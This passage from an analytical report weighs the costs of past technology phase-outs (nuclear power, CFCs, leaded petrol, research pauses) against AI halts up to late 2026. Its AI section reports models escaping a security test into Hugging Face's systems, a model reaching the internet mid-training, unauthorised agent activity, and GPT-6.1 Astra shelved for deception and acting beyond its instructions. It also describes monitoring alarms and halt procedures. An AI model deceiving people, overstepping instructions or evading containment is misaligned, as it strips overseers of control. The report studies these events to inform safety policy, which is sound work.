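The other two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, were already due to run until 2035 under a deal between the government and their owner, the French company Engie. The government began negotiating to keep them open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Under the deal, the state took a half share in both reactors. It also took over responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion, so taxpayers will pay the difference if the waste costs more than that.

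The repeal opened the way to more ambitious plans. The government wants to run the two reactors for another ten years after 2035, build new ones and buy all seven existing reactors, including those that have closed. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft*, it has also stopped dismantling the closed reactors, though critics fear the policy will cost billions.

*Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Belgium and Engie missed targets of 1 October and 4 November 2026 for an outline deal and set a new one of 12 December. They still disagreed significantly about the price. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

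### When is it worth keeping a return possible?

An owner who keeps a closed plant intact pays for guards, maintenance and staff, and delays other uses of the site. Dismantling the plant saves that money but makes a return more expensive, so the better choice depends on how likely a return is.

On Radiant's figures, restoring Philippsburg 2 would cost €2.7 billion more than restoring Neckarwestheim 2, largely because more of it has been dismantled. If a government could stop dismantling a reactor in Neckarwestheim 2's condition before it reached Philippsburg 2's, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the reactor would be restored, stopping would be worth up to roughly €270 million (10 per cent of €2.7 billion). If upkeep cost €50 million a year, an invented figure, that would justify paying for about five years. With a 2 per cent chance, it would justify only about one.

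Keeping the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant allowed TEPCO to restart a reactor there. Keeping Hamaoka has not yet led to a restart, and Zwentendorf's owners mothballed their plant for seven years without ever using it. Dismantling Philippsburg freed land and a grid connection that now serve other purposes, which was the better choice if Germany never returns to nuclear power.

Germany has made it harder to return to nuclear power. Until 2017, an owner could apply to seal a closed reactor and dismantle it much later. Sealing could have preserved the vessel and the building, which make a restart cheaper than a new plant, though it would not have kept the pumps and turbines ready to run. Parliament abolished that option for power reactors, so owners must keep dismantling them even while politicians debate a return.

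## Which conditions separated the cheap switches from the costly ones?

Germany's reversal was probably the costliest of the five. Germany closed reactors that could have run for about another decade and replaced them mostly with coal. In the cheap switches, people had a less harmful substitute or little long-lived equipment to lose. Advance notice, exceptions and the other conditions mattered less consistently.

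| What stopped | What replaced it | Main cost | Who bore it | How sure the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's reactors | Mostly coal at first, with gas and imports | €3–8 billion a year in the 2010s, mostly deaths from air pollution | People who breathed the pollution, electricity customers | Net cost fairly certain, size very uncertain |
| Austria's Zwentendorf reactor | Existing plants and imports, later coal | Lost electricity, perhaps 3–15 billion schillings at an assumed price gap | Publicly owned utilities | Rough calculation, no study |
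| CFCs (US figures) | Other methods, HCFCs and HFCs | $1 billion to almost $100 billion | Owners of cars and large buildings, later people with asthma | Forecasts only, partly checked against prices |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | The same work under safety rules, or with synthetic genes | Two or three years' delay at most | Researchers, perhaps patients | One insider's judgement |
| Funding for some gain-of-function experiments, 2014–2017 | Other research under the same grants | Up to about 35 project-years | Researchers | Rough upper limit, no study |

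The cases suggest seven conditions that might make a reversal cheap. The entries below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably rate some of them one step higher or lower.

| Condition | Germany | Austria | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute that works and does little harm | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Little specialised equipment with years of life left | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
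| Incumbents who profit from the replacement | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| A narrow scope with exceptions | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Notice and a stable schedule | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| A procedure for revising the rules | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Few ways for the activity to move elsewhere | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |

The number of conditions a switch met does not predict its cost. The gain-of-function pause fully met only two, yet it seems to have cost little.

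### Harmless substitutes and long-lived equipment

Germany is the strongest evidence that the substitute matters. Households received the same electricity as before, but most of the cost came from how power stations generated it. The gain-of-function pause fits this condition worst. A review panel later found that no safer method would have answered the questions in two of the paused projects equally well, yet stopping them for a few years seems to have done little damage. Research can go without a substitute for a while if nobody urgently needs the results.

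Officials cannot always tell in advance how good a substitute will be. Harrington and colleagues note that the 1986 forecast of CFC costs did not account for HFC-134a replacing CFC-12 in cooling. They also describe the opposite mistake, from 1988, when the EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. The EPA correctly predicted how farmers would respond, but the substitutes worked much less well on potatoes. The resulting spread of a plant virus may alone have cost more than $100 million, and the EPA allowed aldicarb again in some places.

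The loss from giving up old equipment depends on how much more cheaply it could have kept doing the job than its replacement, and for how long. The best evidence comes from comparing uses of CFCs under the same treaty. Hairspray makers switched quickly and saved money, while owners of large chillers faced high costs. The Zwentendorf nuclear plant fits less well. It was new when its owners gave it up, but Austrians might have closed it after Chernobyl anyway.

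Collingridge gave similar advice. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Genus and Stirling explain that he preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody could know the control cost beforehand. The two research halts fit this advice, because laboratories could use most of their rooms, instruments and staff for other experiments.

### Notice, exceptions and revision

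Lack of notice also added to the cost in Germany, where reactor owners had invested because of the short-lived 2010 extension. The recombinant DNA halt began without notice too, but it cost little at first. This is probably because notice helps owners by letting them use up what they already have, and in that case they had hardly anything.

The CFC schedule gave years of notice but was not stable. American rules cut production to 25 per cent of the 1986 level in 1994, and the final deadline had been brought forward by four years, which raised the cost. Lieberman complains that a few months after the president accepted the earlier date, NASA admitted its prediction was wrong, yet the date stood.

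Narrowing the scope of a halt reduces its cost, but usually reduces its benefit too. Zwentendorf was a single power station, and its owners still lost all of its output. Exceptions can lower the cost with little loss of benefit when they spare the uses where stopping would do the most harm and the least good. The 2014 pause is the best example, because officials released almost half of the affected projects, including urgent work on MERS.

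Recombinant DNA offers the clearest evidence that the speed of revision matters, since slow changes to the NIH rules may account for a third or more of the delay. But being able to change a rule is not enough. Germany kept changing its reactors' closing dates and probably paid more as a result. The CFC treaty's deadlines also moved, but it had fixed review dates and expert panels, so companies knew when the limits might change and could guess that they would tighten. This gave them some of the benefits of a stable schedule.

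### Conditions that mostly affect who pays and what the switch achieves

DuPont, which owned patents on several promising CFC substitutes, is the best example of an incumbent that expected to profit from a replacement. Germany's nuclear phase-out fits this pattern badly, because it was costly even though most electricity producers profited. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that the phase-out raised electricity prices, so most producers earned more while their customers paid more. The higher profits did not reduce the number of deaths from coal smoke.

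An incumbent's profit affects how strongly the industry objects to a switch more than it affects the total cost, though it can lower the cost indirectly by drawing investment into substitutes. Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to changing course, because rivals put their effort into improving the same technology. But the prospect of limits on CFCs led competitors to put some of that effort into substitutes.

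Stopping an activity from moving elsewhere mainly increases the benefit of a switch. The EPA expected a global CFC treaty to benefit Americans far more than U.S. action alone, at the same cost. The gain-of-function pause was cheap even though laboratories with private or foreign money could continue the research. This probably helped keep the cost down, but any danger from their work also continued.

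An emission rule can defeat its own purpose if it increases imports. Harrington and colleagues cite evidence that a 1993 standard for American coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for making steel, added to a rise in coke imports. People near American plants got cleaner air, but worldwide emissions probably did not improve.

### Were the research halts cheap, or only small?

The gain-of-function pause was cheap partly because the field was tiny. Relative to its field, the pause was at least as severe as Germany's nuclear phase-out. It stopped 11 of the 21 affected projects for 38 months, while the phase-out cut nuclear output by an average of 38 per cent between 2011 and 2017.

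Stopping the 11 projects probably did not have an unmeasured cost as large as Germany's. To match even the lowest estimate for Germany, €3 billion a year, each project would have had to produce knowledge worth about €270 million a year. That is conceivable for one that led to an important vaccine, but very unlikely as an average.

We can be less confident about recombinant DNA, because the field became a large industry. Suppose its future benefits were worth $100 billion in 1974, an invented figure. At the British discount rate of 3.5 per cent, delaying all of them by six months would have cost about $1.7 billion, and delaying them by two years about $6.6 billion. The second figure is similar to the cost of a year of Germany's phase-out, although nobody would have been billed for it. The insulin race suggests a delay of months for at least one major product. The rules were expensive if much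 of the field lost two years or more.

### Were CFCs cheap, or a good bargain?

CFCs were expensive to give up relative to their price. For the first half of the American cut, users paid an average of roughly $2.75 for each kilogram they gave up, while the gases themselves had cost about $1.50 a kilogram. In Germany, the extra fuel, running costs and trade came to $1.6 billion a year, or about $30 for each megawatt-hour of lost nuclear power. That was about half the wholesale price of electricity, although it excludes the cost of building new power stations.

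The order reverses when harm is included. Jarvis and colleagues estimate in a working paper that pollution and climate damage added about $200 per megawatt-hour to the cost of Germany's switch. The CFC treaty, by contrast, prevented damage worth far more than the switch cost, so the CFC phase-out is better described as good value than as cheap.

The usual estimates also omit the time managers spend on compliance instead of other work, and the effect of a higher price in one industry on others that buy from it. Harrington and colleagues cite economic models in which the long-run social cost of regulation exceeds direct spending by 30 to 50 per cent. At that rate, the roughly $400 million a year for the first half of the CFC cut would become $520 million to $600 million, still much less than the benefits.

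### What five cases cannot show

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, especially when the conditions occur together. Germany and Austria both lacked a harmless substitute and gave up specialised equipment, so we cannot tell which condition mattered more by comparing them with the research halts. Comparisons within one case, such as hairspray against chillers, are more useful because the treaty and the dates were the same.

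The cases are also well known, and the conditions were drawn from them after the outcomes were known. People argued about these decisions for years, which produced memoirs, lawsuits and cost estimates. Quieter phase-outs, such as that of the incandescent light bulb, attract less study. The losses are also measured in different units, and converting deaths or lost research into money requires assumptions that can change how the cases rank.

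Larger collections of cases have a similar problem. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 American environmental rules. It found that researchers tend to study costs where data already exist, often at power stations, and that only a few studies provide information about a rule's total cost. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, the way companies complied differed substantially from what officials had expected. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the retrospective study when a government adopts the rule.

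The review by Harrington and colleagues may over-represent rules that cost less than expected. Eight of its 25 rules used market incentives, although such rules were a tiny share of all regulation, and officials had overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. The paper is also inconsistent about how often officials underestimated total costs. Its abstract gives six rules, but its results table gives two, and six is the number for costs per unit. The table's 12 overestimates and two underestimates therefore show a stronger tendency to overestimate total costs than the abstract does.

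### Leaded petrol as a check

The end of leaded petrol in the United States is a test from outside the five cases. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s because it cheaply raised octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early. Cars from the 1975 model year onwards needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters. Lead use would therefore have declined as old cars wore out, but the EPA moved faster because of evidence that lead harmed children's brains. It cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986, and a full ban followed in 1996.

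Two conditions clearly held when refiners cut lead from gasoline. They had workable substitutes, mainly extra processing and other additives. The EPA's own analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), found that they could also meet the new limit with existing equipment. One of the additives, MTBE, later raised health concerns, much as HFCs turned out to warm the climate.

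Some incumbents gained as well. Large refiners had already invested in making unleaded petrol, and several realised that strict rules would help them against smaller competitors (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). Small refiners and the makers of lead additives objected. Many very small refineries closed, but they had also just lost their favourable treatment under federal oil controls.

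Refiners had little notice, as the first stage of the steep cut took effect 11 months after the EPA proposed it in August 1984. But they could trade rights to use lead, and those that cut early in 1985 could save their unused rights for the next two years. Small refiners that could not afford new equipment bought rights from larger ones. *Leading the Charge*, a study of the politics behind the scheme, argues that trading mattered even more for building agreement than for saving money. Traded rights grew from around 7 per cent of the lead used in the third quarter of 1983 to more than half in the second quarter of 1987.

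The EPA forecast that cutting lead in gasoline would cost $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million in 1992. These costs were less than a third of the expected benefits, even without counting the disputed effects on adults' blood pressure. The agency expected that letting refiners save lead rights for later use would cut the cost by about $200 million over three years. Newell and Rogers think the true saving was larger, because refiners saved rights to 10.6 billion grams of lead, while the EPA had expected at most 9.1 billion.

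Nobody later measured the total cost, so even this celebrated success is supported only by a forecast and some indirect evidence. Harrington and colleagues nevertheless judge the forecast accurate, though possibly too high. Refiners gave up leaded petrol faster than expected, and the price gap between leaded and unleaded petrol narrowed as the EPA had predicted. World oil prices then collapsed, which hid any effect the rule had on petrol prices.

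The rules on refiners also achieved less than the total fall in lead suggests. They caused about 36 per cent of the fall between 1979 and 1988, and the replacement of old cars explains most of the rest. Refiners were speeding up a change that was already happening, which is easier than starting one.

The switch away from leaded petrol supports the view that a workable substitute and equipment people can keep using both matter. It also fits the idea that short notice does less damage when owners have little to scrap. But it is another famous success in which several favourable conditions occurred together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

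The phase-out of leaded petrol shows that exceptions can be costly. Aviation and motor racing still use leaded fuel. Near race tracks, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) found more lead in the air and in people's blood, and more deaths among the elderly. They put the damage at more than $1,100 per gram of lead added to the fuel. Other countries took much longer to stop using leaded petrol. In 2002, 117 still used it, and the last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*.

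## What have halts and withdrawals in AI cost so far?

Halts in AI have so far been short and easy to work around, and nobody has published figures for most of their costs. The best evidence comes from Italy, which blocked ChatGPT in April 2023. Economists who studied programmers there first reported a sharp two-day fall in one kind of output, then found no overall fall in a larger study. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, halted some of its own research twice in 2026. It described the first round of changes as very costly but gave no total.

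| What stopped | When | Why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | April 2023, about four weeks | The privacy regulator objected to OpenAI's data collection | OpenAI answered the regulator's concerns |
| GPT-4o, an older model in ChatGPT | August 2025, a few days | OpenAI replaced it with a newer model | Users objected and OpenAI brought it back |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | A US government order | The models returned |
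| Some training at OpenAI | Two weeks in summer 2026 | A security incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | September 2026, until 1 October | A model briefly reached the internet | Training resumed without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October 2026 | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

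### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, four months after its launch. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. Because the block was sudden and nearby countries kept access, economists could compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated the effect of Italy's ChatGPT block using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, subtracting the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy over the same days after the block. If the share of active users had fallen by 3 percentage points in Italy and by 1 point elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect would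 have been a fall of 2 points.

The study reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the block. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 such users in Italy, so about 12 fewer people published a release each day. Broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly, and the effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days.

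Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 50 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day. Over the week, about 9 per cent more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the brief fall in releases was probably due to programmers losing time finding these workarounds.

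*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces their earlier paper and reaches a different result. They used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days before and after Italy's block on ChatGPT. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, except that users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks).

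Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10 per cent more likely to record some productive activity, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT at the time gave many wrong answers that beginners did not notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky also could not rule out that it had been a distraction.

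The second study is more convincing because it covers more people and more kinds of work, and because the same comparison run on earlier dates showed no similar pattern. It still does not show that losing AI is harmless, because programmers in Italy could keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and rival chatbots from Anthropic and Google. When the economists compared people working on the same projects, they also found signs that experienced Italians produced less than their colleagues abroad. The results cover only four days and involve an early chatbot, whereas programmers now use far more capable models for much longer tasks.

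*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes a separate study in which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore used the ban to examine changes in companies' relative market value. Share prices can reflect losses across a whole business, which GitHub records cannot, but they show what investors expected when nobody knew how long the ban would last. Some of the value that Italian companies lost may also have gone to foreign competitors, which would make it a transfer rather than a social cost.

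### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a small halt inside the company. Staff had been trying out a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's usual tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

A larger halt followed that month, after OpenAI's models got out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could safely resume.

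OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability as a further reason for slowing down. More work stopped than the two-week pause suggests. When the post appeared, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, along with a significant number of smaller Astra jobs.

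OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. It estimated that its new system for monitoring what its models do adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run them. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the company and its investors bear the expense, at least at first.

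The monitoring may well use more computing than the pause wasted. Suppose all the machines used for the paused work stood idle for 14 days. At 20 per cent, monitoring the same amount of work would use as much computing in 70 days. This comparison is rough because the 20 per cent applies only to running the models, not to the other computing in training. OpenAI could also have given the idle machines other work, in which case the pause wasted even less. With recombinant DNA, too, the seven-month moratorium was a smaller burden than the safety rules that followed it.

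OpenAI could have introduced the monitoring without stopping anything, so it is not strictly a cost of the pause. It may also make later halts smaller. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause that training run or test.

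On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore set stronger safeguards for the model's release.

### The halt in September

A real incident tested the new procedures on 20 September, when a model in a training run briefly reached the internet, although it was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper.

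OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the models could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption had failed for one run, OpenAI could not rely on it for the others.

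OpenAI announced the wider halt on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Training resumed eleven days after the incident, but the wider halt began later than the incident and may have lasted only about a week.

Customers noticed little, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running. The main losses were researchers' time and the training run, which OpenAI said it would not restart. It planned instead to begin a new run with more safeguards on the model's behaviour. Any work OpenAI has to repeat is a cost of abandoning the old run, but the money already spent on that run is not, because it could not be recovered either way.

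The halt also had a benefit, which is just as hard to value. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, so the danger was real. Valuing the halt properly would require estimating how many more such incidents would have happened if training had continued with the flaw in place, and how much damage they would have done.

OpenAI has since prepared for more halts. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Tools like these bring training closer to what Collingridge called a correctable decision, because staff can find a mistake quickly and stop one job without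 stopping them all. But the September halt showed that one flaw can still affect every job that depends on the same safeguard.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, did not join the August pause, saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The Beijing newspaper later reported that Anthropic had found security incidents of its own, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, and paused non-essential training. If that is correct, Anthropic also gave things up for the sake of caution, including products those engineers would otherwise have built.

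### Models that companies withdrew or never released

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In tests it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. This problem was related to the model's intended advantage, because a model that needs less help also has more chances to act without permission.

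The cancellation probably cost users little. They waited at most two months for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, and they could use existing models in the meantime. Their loss depends on how much better GPT-6.1 Astra would have been than those models. If the improvement had been worth a hypothetical $100 million a month to users, a two-month wait would have cost them $200 million, less any harm a deceptive model would have done. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so such delays may recur.

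According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This withdrawal was more abrupt than the halts at OpenAI and, unlike them, took away models that customers were already using. Some customers probably switched to Anthropic's older models and others to its competitors. Sales that moved to a competitor were only a transfer, so the social cost was mainly the work that customers did worse, later or not at all during those 19 days. Economists could estimate this cost much as they did in Italy, by comparing companies that had relied on the two models with similar companies that had not.

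A newer model is not always a good substitute for an older one. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users objected, so within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others simply liked how it wrote. Testing the two models' abilities would not have revealed either loss. The mistake was easy to correct because OpenAI still had the model and only had to offer it again.

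### Why short halts say little about a long one

In each of these episodes, people had alternatives. Italian programmers could use other AI tools or get around the block, and OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had. This reduced the cost of each halt. A ban on all such tools in many countries at once would remove most of these alternatives. A general halt to training would leave existing models in use, but nobody would get better ones from a competitor.

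A halt at one company also produces different losses from a halt across the industry. When OpenAI paused, its rivals could catch up and win customers, so part of OpenAI's loss was their gain. If every company stopped together, none would lose ground to the others, but everyone would wait longer for whatever the next models could do. Even if OpenAI published its accounts, they would therefore overstate the overall loss from competition and miss most of the loss from delay.

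In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for joint action by the leading developers, supported by governments, to keep progress in step with safety. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expects to have to pause again, according to the same article, so more evidence about short halts at a single company is likely.

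A year-long halt could cost more or less than 26 times as much as a two-week halt. Researchers will wait two weeks for a training run to restart, and they can do other work in the meantime. Over a year, many would leave for other jobs and expensive computer chips would become outdated. Other losses would shrink as people adapted, as they did in Italy within days. None of the halts lasted long enough to show which effect would be larger.

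## Which of the historical conditions hold for AI?

Withdrawing a single AI model would meet most of the conditions that made earlier switches cheap. Pausing the training of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, would only partly meet several of them. Moving to a different kind of AI would meet almost none, mainly because nobody has yet shown that the proposed alternatives can do the same work.

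The table shows how the seven conditions from the historical cases apply to these three switches as of late 2026. As before, the entries are judgements.

| Condition | Pausing frontier training | Withdrawing one model | Moving to a different kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute that works and does little harm | Partly | Mostly | Not yet shown |
| Little specialised equipment with years of life left | Partly | Yes | Partly |
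| Incumbents who profit from the replacement | Partly | Partly | No |
| A narrow scope with exceptions | Partly | Yes | No |
| Notice and a stable schedule | No | Partly | No |
| A procedure for revising the rules | Partly | Yes | No |
| Few ways for the activity to move elsewhere | Partly | Partly | No |

### What could replace a frontier model?

The closest substitute for the newest AI model is an older one, and how close it comes depends on its age. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, a model two months older than the best one can handle tasks about two-thirds as long, and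 a model a year older only a tenth as long. A customer who loses access to the newest model therefore loses little if the previous one is recent.

During a pause on training, people would keep every model they already use and lose only improvements. Some improvements, such as lower running costs, could continue. Meta expects to make its AI model Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a quarterly tally of technology companies' investment. But companies often cut costs by training smaller models, which a pause would have to allow. Existing models would also keep doing whatever harm they do now, including helping hackers.

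Narrow systems do one job, such as forecasting the weather or predicting a protein's shape. They can replace a frontier model where the job has one well-defined output, but they cannot carry out a loosely worded instruction across several programs, which is much of what customers now want from AI agents.

A more ambitious substitute is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. A chemist could ask which of ten compounds was most likely to work, but would then have to run the experiment and decide what to try next. An agent could do some of that work, so the main loss from using Scientist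 AI instead would be the labour that agents save.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system to check an agent's planned actions and block the dangerous ones. This would add a safeguard to frontier models without replacing them, and its cost would be closer to that of OpenAI's monitoring system than to that of a phase-out.

Scientist AI was a research plan when it was proposed, and the main unknown is how well it would do ordinary paid work. A substitute need not be on sale before a switch begins, since car makers committed to HFC-134a before any factory produced it commercially. But chemists already knew that HFC-134a worked as a refrigerant. Scientist AI could also cause harm of its own, since a person could act on a dangerous answer it gave.

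### How much of the equipment could do something else?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in that quarter was outside its cloud-computing business.

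The loss from a pause is the difference between the value of what the equipment would have done and the value of its next best use. Counting these sums as the loss would repeat the mistake people make about Zwentendorf.

Google's accounts help to set an upper limit on what idle equipment could cost. About 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the four companies split their $730 billion the same way, they would spend about $475 billion on servers and networking equipment in 2026. Leaving all of it idle for a year would waste a sixth of its useful life, worth about $79 billion.

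The real loss would be much smaller, because chips that train models can also run them. If a pause left a quarter of the equipment idle (a made-up share, for illustration), the waste would be about $20 billion a year. Demand for computing seems to exceed supply. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. But some of that demand comes from developers who rent machines for training, and a pause would reduce it. Owners would then have to lower their prices, which would transfer money to their customers.

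Withdrawing one model strands almost no equipment, because the same machines can run another. A move to Scientist AI would probably use many of the same chips too, since Bengio and colleagues also want to build it from neural networks. A ban on most uses of AI would destroy most of the chips' value, because they do fast, low-precision arithmetic that suits few other jobs. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, much as Austria reused Zwentendorf's power lines for a coal plant.

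Borrowing makes the industry more sensitive to a halt. AI-related borrowers issued $599 billion of debt in 2026 by one estimate and more than $680 billion by a Federal Reserve measure, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Bank of England estimates the largest cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets.

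Lenders were already nervous in October. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) that yields on some bonds and loans for AI infrastructure had risen above 10 per cent. The cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX against default had reached levels more typical of risky borrowers.

A default mostly moves a loss from borrower to lender, so it adds little to the social cost by itself. A wave of defaults could do real damage by making it harder for sound businesses to borrow. But if lenders would have stopped funding data centres even without a pause, part of that damage should not be attributed to the pause.

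The cost of stopping is growing quickly. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Society can still avoid much of this spending, because suppliers have not yet made many of the goods. Each year of construction turns more of it into sunk cost, as happened at Zwentendorf between 1972 and 1978.

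### Would the leading companies profit?

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Leading AI companies have a similar but weaker motive to support a pause, because they could keep selling their best models without paying to train the next ones. The savings would help the four large technology companies, whose combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

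Each AI laboratory would want its rivals to stop too, and a rule that bound them all, as the Montreal Protocol bound DuPont's foreign competitors, could preserve the leaders' advantage. But investors have paid for rapid growth, and borrowers need it to repay their debts. Chip makers would lose orders even if the rule was fair to the laboratories.

When a company withdraws a model, it can keep its customers if it has a good replacement. If a government forces the withdrawal, rivals may gain more. Nobody has an obvious interest in moving the industry to a different kind of AI, because no leading company makes its money from one. A company that owned a working Scientist AI might lobby for limits on agents. Its support would make the rules easier to pass, but legislators would have to check that it was not simply trying to shut out smaller competitors.

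### Scope, notice and revision

A rule that withdraws a named model is easy to understand, and regulators can exempt users such as hospitals. A pause on frontier training needs a threshold. The computing used in training is fairly easy to measure, but as methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models below any fixed limit. A rule against agents would be harder still to define, because the same model can answer questions or, when connected to other software, act on its own. When gain-of-function research was suspended in 2025, officials disagreed badly about a vague definition.

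*Social Control of Technological Risks* helps explain why the choice of target matters. It lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technologies among the hardest to manage, a description that fits the everyday use of general AI models. It also finds that societies have managed some complex and dangerous systems, such as nuclear power and aviation, well. In these cases, technically competent organisations ran relatively few facilities or used highly standardised designs, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

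Frontier training looks more like nuclear power in that only a few organisations do it, in large data centres. That is a good reason to put controls on training as well as on use. The comparison is imperfect because operators of reactors and aircraft learn from years of experience with stable designs, while frontier models change every few months.

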